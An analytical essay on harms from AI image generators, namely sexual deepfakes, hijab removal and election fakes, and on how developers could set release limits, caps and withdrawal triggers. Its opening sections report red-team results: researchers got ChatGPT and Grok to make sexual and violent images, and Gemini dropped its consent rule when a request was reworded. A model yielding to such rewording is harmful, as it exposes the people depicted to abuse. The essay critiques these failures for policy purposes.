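In 2026 the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images of invented adults. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that OpenAI responded with new safeguards. Mindgard had previously shown that ChatGPT could be used to make nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers then found another way to make them. In July they found that the prompt used for the images of invented adults also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak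 creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

A determined security researcher can break most safeguards, so these results don't show how often ordinary users succeed, but they do show that blocking one method may not block another. A company that responds only to reported failures depends on testers finding a weakness before abusers do.

Other tests show that a model can follow its rules and still harm someone, because the rules define the harm too narrowly. On October 1, 2026, the Guardian published the results of a test that asked four chatbots to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) explains that both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT's answer distinguished changing a head covering from exposing the body. Grok offered a "less explicit version" of the dress edit, which could have left the woman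 in underwear.

Google's Gemini at first declined to remove a woman's hijab because it could not alter a person's appearance without their consent. But when the tester asked it to make her look more "western", it produced a picture of her with her hair uncovered, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Anthropic's Claude, which cannot edit images, answered that it would not make such a change.

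The Guardian used few pictures, and the woman in them did not exist, so its tests can't show how often this happens to real women. But they reveal two weaknesses. A rule based on nudity misses this kind of violation, as in the hijab example from AI Forensics. A rule based on consent would cover it, but Gemini stopped applying that rule after a change of wording. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, so the gap affects several religious groups.

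By contrast, much of the harm from fake election pictures is diffuse. A fabricated photograph may seriously damage one candidate, but it also misleads many voters, each of whom loses little. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again before the November midterms. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one company.

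NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of NewsGuard's tests. In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, the failure rate for political prompts was 0.35% for one model and 0.71% for the other.

The two organisations used different prompts, and OpenAI counted pictures that broke its own policy, while NewsGuard counted pictures that conveyed a falsehood about a candidate. A picture could therefore fail NewsGuard's test and pass OpenAI's. Similarly, if a developer's policy does not forbid bikini edits, its model can produce many of them and still have a low failure rate for sexual images.

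The election tests suggest that content rules are unreliable for diffuse harms as well as concentrated ones. Yet OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions election interference but not sexual images. Companies and legislators seem more willing to recognise a catastrophic risk when it harms a whole society or its institutions than when it harms many separate people.

### What open-weight developers disclose

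Developers who publish weights have the strongest reason to test before release, because they cannot correct the model afterwards. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video models to see what the developers had done about sexual content. They also wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX.

The table shows five of the ten, with OpenAI's hosted image model for comparison.

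| Model and developer | Rule on sexual images made without consent | Filtering of training data | Tests for sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x, Alibaba | None in the licence | One sentence | None reported |
| Stable Video Diffusion, Stability AI | Two sections of the licence forbid them | None reported | None reported |
| HunyuanVideo, Tencent | One line of the licence forbids them | None reported | None reported |
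| CogVideoX, Z.AI | None in the licence | Unspecified, mentioned by email | Unspecified, mentioned by email |
| Cosmos, Nvidia | One sentence of the licence forbids them | None reported | Attempts to elicit sexual content, including CSAM |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI | Usage policies forbid sexual deepfakes | Classifiers reduce explicit material | Failure rates published, but not by victim group |

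The developers of the other five families disclosed no more. Five of the ten licences mentioned non-consensual intimate images. No developer reported training a model to resist producing sexual content, releasing it in stages to watch for misuse, or testing whether users could add the ability by fine-tuning. The last omission is serious because fine-tuned variants account for much of the abuse, and a developer that tests only the original model would miss them.

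A licence seems to offer little protection on its own, because it gives the developer no practical way to see what anonymous users do at home. Stability AI devoted two sections of its licence for Stable Video Diffusion to these images, but that model accounted for 45.5% of the search hits that Kamachee and colleagues found in sexual forums on Reddit. Mochi 1, whose licence does not mention these images, accounted for 0.2%. These figures do not show that licences encourage abuse, since Stable Video Diffusion was also the most popular of the ten models in the general forums.

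Cosmos, the one family with published tests for sexual content, accounted for under 0.1% of the hits in the sexual forums but 6% in the general ones. Testing may explain the difference, but Nvidia built Cosmos for training robots and other machines, so people looking for pornography may have had little interest in it anyway.

A developer may have addressed these harms without saying so in its technical report. Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English, so they may have missed disclosures from the several Chinese companies they covered. The researchers also point out that companies have little incentive to disclose more, because disclosure invites scrutiny that less open competitors avoid. For example, critics can question the failure rates OpenAI published, but they lack the figures to calculate a margin of error for Wan.

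Measuring use after release is no substitute for testing. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues also looked at Reddit discussions of Grok's video generator. Relative to its share of ordinary discussions, Grok's share of sexual discussions was much lower than Wan's or Stable Video Diffusion's. Weeks later, users began using Grok to alter other people's photographs on a huge scale. The Reddit figures concerned a different feature and did not indicate what people would do once they could edit photographs in public.

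If a developer has no stopping rule, someone else has to intervene later. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that AI Forensics found that most of the leading image editors already public on Hugging Face would undress a woman on request, and that France's high commissioner for children then referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

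### Should catastrophic risks have separate rules?

There are good reasons to treat catastrophic risks separately. A company has to decide how to prevent a biological attack before one happens, with help from specialists and on indirect evidence. Image abuse, however, is frequent enough that a host can watch what people try, fix a filter within days and measure the result.

A simple rule for stopping a release also works poorly for image abuse. Almost any capable image model will produce some forbidden pictures, so a developer that let one failure stop a release could release almost none of them. And if dozens of harms could each stop a release, the people who run the process might have less time for the risks that could kill thousands.

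These arguments support different tests and limits, but they do not show that sexual images need no limit. A company could set a maximum failure rate before testing and delay the launch if the model exceeded it, without treating the danger as similar to a biological attack.

The argument that developers can learn from releasing a model also doesn't account for the people harmed before a problem is fixed. A host can restore its filter, but women shown in images that users made in the meantime can't recover every copy. The argument fails altogether for open weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

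Separate rules can also distort a decision inside the company. The launch team has a date and a revenue forecast to meet, and perhaps a rival's announcement to answer. For biological risks, someone has to explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. If no one has to do the same for sexual images, the company can easily launch regardless of the test results and respond to concerns by improving the filter later. Careful staff might still insist on a delay, but they would have no published commitment to cite.

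The EU's ban sets no maximum failure rate and leaves out most bikini edits and the removal of a hijab, so it does not fully supply the limit missing from developers' policies. A developer's own rules may be the only protection against the harms the ban leaves out, and none of the policies described here specifies how much would be too much.

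## Turning principles into a release rule

To decide how much harm is too much, a developer has to compare the options it has. Suppose a company has built an image editor that 100 million people would use. Each user would gain one unit of benefit, and each person whom users depict in an abusive sexual image would lose 2,000 units. The company has three options:

- Option A is to release the editor without safeguards, which leads to 20,000 victims.
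- Option B is to release it with safeguards that cut the number of victims to 2,000 but also cut users' benefits by 2%.
- Option C is to withhold it, so that nobody gains or loses anything.

These numbers are illustrative. A real company could estimate its number of users fairly well, but it would know much less about the number of victims and least about how much each one loses.

### Adding up the gains and losses

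| Millions of units | A: no safeguards | B: safeguards | C: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' benefits | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| Victims' losses | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Net value, counting every unit equally | 60 | 94 | 0 |
| Net value, counting victims' losses five times | −100 | 78 | 0 |
| Net value, counting victims' losses 25 times | −900 | −2 | 0 |

Someone who counts every unit equally would release the editor with safeguards (Option B). Someone who counts victims' losses five times would do the same, but would rather withhold the editor than release it without safeguards (Option A). If *w* is the weight on victims' losses, Option B has a net value of 98 − 4*w* million units, so it beats withholding if *w* is below 24.5. Option A beats withholding only if *w* is below 2.5.

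The choice between A and B hardly depends on how much weight victims' losses get. Users lose 2 million units from the safeguards, while victims are spared a loss of 36 million, so leaving the safeguards out would be better only if a unit lost by a victim counted for less than an eighteenth of a unit lost by a user. One way to reach that result is to hold users solely responsible for the images they make, and so give victims' losses no weight in the developer's decision.

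### Comparing one person with another

Now suppose that 200 million people have photographs online that someone could misuse. Without safeguards, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a victim and an expected loss of 0.2 units. With safeguards, the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss is 0.02. On the ex ante view, which judges each person's prospects beforehand, a user who would lose 0.98 units if the company withheld the editor has a stronger complaint than someone with an expected loss of 0.02. The company may therefore choose Option B. It should also prefer B to A, because the safeguards reduce each person's expected loss by 0.18 and each user's benefit by only 0.02.

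Both results assume that everyone in a group is in the same position. Anyone whose own risk is above about 1 in 2,000 has an expected loss greater than the average user's gain, and this would include many well-known actors. The company might have to block their names before it could justify Option B to them.

The safeguards may also burden some users more than others. If 2 million identifiable users lose their whole unit and everyone else loses nothing, each of those users has a complaint of one unit against the safeguards, compared with 0.18 for a person at risk without them. A strict ex ante comparison would then favour Option A. The better response is to find out which users the filter refuses and fix it for them, because choosing Option A would let 18,000 more people become victims.

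On the ex post view, which counts a future victim's loss in full, the complaint against Option B is 2,000 units. No user with less than that at stake could outweigh it, so the company should withhold the editor. The relevance view leads to the same decision if every user gains about one unit, because claims that small do not count against a victim's.

The relevance view could permit Option B if some users gain a great deal. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as a victim's, which means at least 200 units. If 20,000 users would each lose 200 units without the editor, their claims would total 4 million units, equal to those of the 2,000 victims. Those users are only one in 5,000 and would receive about 4% of the total benefit.

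### Allowing for other tools

The company might argue that 80% of the abuse under Option B would happen anyway with other tools. The editor's marginal risk would then be 400 victims and 0.8 million units of loss. The break-even weight would rise from 24.5 to 98 ÷ 0.8, or 122.5, which makes the case for release look much stronger.

But users may be able to switch tools too. If they could get 80% of their benefit elsewhere, the release adds only 19.6 million units of benefit, and the break-even weight returns to 24.5. If *r* is the share of abuse that would happen anyway and *s* the share of benefit that users could replace, then

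break-even weight = 24.5 × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *r*).

If users could replace 95% of their benefit and abusers only 80% of their images, the break-even weight would be about 6.

Substitution matters less when comparing individuals. The 400 additional victims would still lose 2,000 units each, so the ex post objection remains. The safeguards also remain worthwhile. If 80% of the abuse they prevent moved to other tools, they would still spare 3,600 people a total of 7.2 million units, against a loss of 2 million units. About 94% of it would have to move before the safeguards did more harm than good.

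### Two break-even points

A break-even figure is useful when nobody knows the true one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing public spending, calls it a "switching value" and requires officials to calculate it for their preferred option. When they cannot put a price on a benefit, they can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision and explain whether that is likely.

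If one unit is worth a dollar, adding the safeguards is worthwhile when a victim loses more than $111. Withholding the editor is better than releasing it with safeguards when a victim loses more than $49,000. The two sets of assumptions about depression discussed earlier gave losses of 0.1 and three quality-adjusted life years. At $50,000 per year, a round figure chosen for illustration, those losses are worth $5,000 and $150,000. The safeguards are clearly worthwhile at either figure, but withholding the editor is better only at $150,000.

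So almost every rule favours adding the safeguards, even with very poor data about victims. The main dispute is about the 2,000 people who would still become victims, and better data would settle only part of it. Someone who counts all units equally needs to know how much each victim loses, but someone who takes the ex post view already knows enough to object.

Developers may also underestimate how many victims remain. HM Treasury requires officials to adjust their forecasts for optimism, ideally based on how far off past forecasts were. If a company's earlier products had produced three times as many victims as it predicted, it should expect 6,000 victims under Option B, and the break-even weight would fall from 24.5 to about 8.

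### What governments' weights measure

Some governments already give certain people's gains and losses more weight than others'. In Britain, officials can calculate a group's weight from its median income, adjusted for household size and make-up. They divide the national median, adjusted in the same way, by the group's median and raise the result to the power of 1.3. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, so £1,000 for one of its households counts as about £2,460. A group with twice the national median gets a weight of about 0.4.

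The power of 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Estimates differ, even within HM Treasury. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which deals with costs and benefits at different dates, cites values from 1.0 to 1.5 and uses 1.0. Over that range, the weight for the poorer group varies from 2 to 2.8.

The United States briefly had a similar policy. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, revised Circular A-4, its guide to assessing the costs and benefits of new rules. Agencies could weight effects by income using a power of 1.4, but they still had to publish the traditional estimates (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OMB revoked the revision and reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, as an executive order required (White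 House, 2025). Britain's 2026 guide, by contrast, encourages weighting more strongly than before, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*.

These weights correct for differences in income, not for the severity of a harm. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains that they are meant to make a dollar of recorded impact represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. The units in the image editor example already measure welfare, so they don't need an income weight.

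Income weights would also be far too small to settle the example. The British formula would give victims a weight of five only if their median income was below 30% of the national figure, and a weight of 24.5 only if it was about a twelfth. A rich film star would get a weight below one. Women would get extra weight only if their median income was lower, and a 10% gap would add just 15%.

A weight of five on victims' losses therefore has to express a moral judgement that grave losses deserve priority. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* argues that analysts should correct for an extra dollar being worth less to people with higher incomes, but should not use weights to express concern about how welfare is distributed. On that approach, a developer would report the 2,000 victims' losses separately, without multiplying them, and let its decision-makers judge.

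Weighting physical harm by income can have odd results. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function* warns that applying the American weights to the risk of death could lead to unequal protection. Suppose someone with twice the median income would pay twice as much as someone with the median income to avoid the same risk. The American formula gives her a weight of 0.38, so her safety would count 76% as much as the other person's.

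GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* objects that weights hide a value judgement behind numbers that look scientific. That is a fair criticism of a single weighted total. But counting every dollar equally is also a value judgement, since it treats a dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one. Publishing both totals, as the British guide requires, lets readers see how much the weights matter. A developer could likewise publish its totals with several different weights on victims' losses.

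### A cap on the remaining harm

Before testing a model, a developer could also decide how many victims it would accept, and refuse to release the model if it expected more. Safety regulators already set similar limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public, and above 1 in 1,000 for a worker. The American acid rain programme, created in 1990, instead capped the total sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit.

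For an image editor, a cap on the total number of victims would be stricter than a maximum failure rate. If users make a million abusive requests a year and 0.5% succeed, they get 5,000 abusive images. If the number of requests doubles, they get 10,000 at the same failure rate. A developer that limits only the failure rate could therefore stay within its limit while the number of victims rises every year.

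Many people will object that a cap of 2,000 victims amounts to permission to harm 2,000 people. A developer can reply that it already accepts some victims whenever it releases a model with a known failure rate, and that publishing a number lets others challenge its decision. This reply won't satisfy anyone who thinks a single foreseeable victim is too many. A company well below its cap might also stop improving its safeguards. British regulators address this by expecting companies to keep reducing risks even below the limit, as far as is reasonably practicable.

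A cap is also hard to enforce because nobody can count all the victims. Counting only reported cases would reward a company for making abuse hard to report. A host could instead test a random sample of real requests to estimate how many abusive images its filters missed. Outside auditors could check the method.

New EU labelling rules may help a little. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since December 2, 2026, providers of generative systems already on the market in August have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. However, a label that only marks an image as AI-generated does not show whose model made it, and people may remove the label.

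### Reporting by victim group

Even if a developer stays below its cap, nearly all the remaining victims could come from one group. Suppose that under Option B, 1,600 of the 2,000 victims are women, and that the people at risk are half women and half men. Each woman then has a 1 in 62,500 chance of becoming a victim, compared with 1 in 250,000 for each man. A developer that publishes only the average of 1 in 100,000 hides that difference.

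Since 2017, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. Public bodies must consider how their decisions affect groups protected by equality law. HM Treasury tells officials to set out who gains and who loses when a proposal has significant effects on different groups. A developer could similarly report separate failure rates for pictures of women and men, adults and apparent minors, and people in religious dress. It would need much larger tests than OpenAI's, because a handful of failures is too few to show a difference between groups.

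The main objection is privacy. To find out whether users target Muslim women or gay men, a company might have to record people's religion or sexuality, including that of people who never agreed to use its product. The European Union's amended AI Act allows but does not require companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Companies must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

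European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, fears that the change will make it routine to use sensitive data in AI development. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Amnesty International, Access Now and six other organisations, adds that replacing names with codes offers too little protection because AI tools can re-identify people.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by testing with AI-generated photographs, as the Guardian did when it investigated the removal of hijabs. These tests show whether safeguards protect some groups less well, but they don't show whose photographs users choose to upload, which mattered more in the Grok data. Developers could publish rough counts of apparent women and men without storing anyone's identity, and leave more sensitive categories to occasional studies by independent researchers.

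### A duty to add cheap and effective safeguards

The numerical example suggests a simpler rule under which a developer must add any safeguard that prevents a lot of harm at little cost. British safety law has contained a similar duty for decades. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

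That standard requires more than a favourable total. Suppose a further safeguard under Option B would halve the number of victims again, sparing them a loss of 2 million units, but would make users lose 2 million units. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally would be indifferent. The British standard would require the developer to add the safeguard, because the users' loss is equal to the victims' gain and so is not grossly disproportionate to it.

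The EU's ban on nudification tools has created a comparable duty for image models by requiring "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records that Parliament passed the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

EDRi considers the harm severe but argues that a broadly worded ban could encourage companies to filter too much, which could affect sex workers, information about sexual health, and adults who make sexual images of themselves by choice. EDRi also argues that the law's focus on body parts and identifiable people misses the real issue, consent.

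Developers are most likely to over-filter when a regulator measures only how much abuse a filter blocks. A duty that also counted refusals of harmless requests would give them a reason not to. A developer would have to show that a safeguard stops abuse without falling too heavily on groups such as sex workers or sexual health charities. If the safeguard did fall too heavily on them, the developer would have to look for a more precise one.

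Companies also need to know what the duty requires, but the new ban took effect before they had final guidance on it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the ban, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

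The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament said Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium had a draft law to appoint its regulators but no date for a vote.

### Triggers for withdrawal

A developer could announce in advance what would make it withdraw a model or switch off a feature. For instance, it might disable edits to uploaded photographs if more than 0.5% of a weekly sample of edits were abusive, and restore them only after an outside test. Setting the threshold early would make it harder to find excuses for keeping the feature on once the product was popular.

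In 1999 an American manufacturer withdrew RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, after reports that some infants had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, but kept the rest of the service running. Neither company had committed to a numerical trigger beforehand.

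The vaccine also illustrates the main objection to automatic withdrawal. The virus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine might have prevented many more deaths than it caused. A rule that counts only the harms a product causes can lead to a bad decision when withdrawing it does equally grave harm. Disabling one feature of an image editor rarely has such consequences, so a developer can set a low threshold for switching off a feature and a much higher one for withdrawing the whole model.

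Triggers are of little use once a model's weights are public. For decisions that are hard to reverse, HM Treasury recommends considering the value of keeping options open until more information is available. A developer could host a model first and decide separately whether to publish the weights, doing so only if abuse stayed below the trigger. The developer would still have to test what users could add by fine-tuning.

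### A formal voice for survivors

Someone has to decide what counts as abuse, how low to set a cap and when to switch a feature off. Survivors know things about the harm that a product team may miss, such as why a picture of someone in leggings can be devastating in one community and harmless in another. A developer could give a panel of survivors the test results before a release, pay them for their time, and publish its reasons whenever it rejected their advice.

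A 2015 law created the US Advisory Council on Human Trafficking, whose members are trafficking survivors who advise federal agencies on their policies. By contrast, EDRi criticises the EU for adding the nudification ban to a bill to simplify the AI Act without adequately consulting affected communities.

The hardest question is who can speak for a group whose members disagree, as women do about sexual imagery. Some survivors want a feature removed, while others would keep it if the company responded quickly to reports. A panel recruited through support organisations would leave out victims who have told nobody, and a company could choose members likely to agree with it.

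An independent body could choose panel members with different experiences, including men, sex workers and women from religious minorities. The panel could publish its disagreements alongside its advice, so that a company could not present one member's view as the view of all women.

If the panel could veto releases, the choice of its members would matter more, because a few people could then decide what millions of others may use. Letting the panel demand test results and a written answer is easier to justify, but the company could still ignore its advice. One compromise would be to let the panel delay a release for a fixed period while outside experts test the risk its members have identified.
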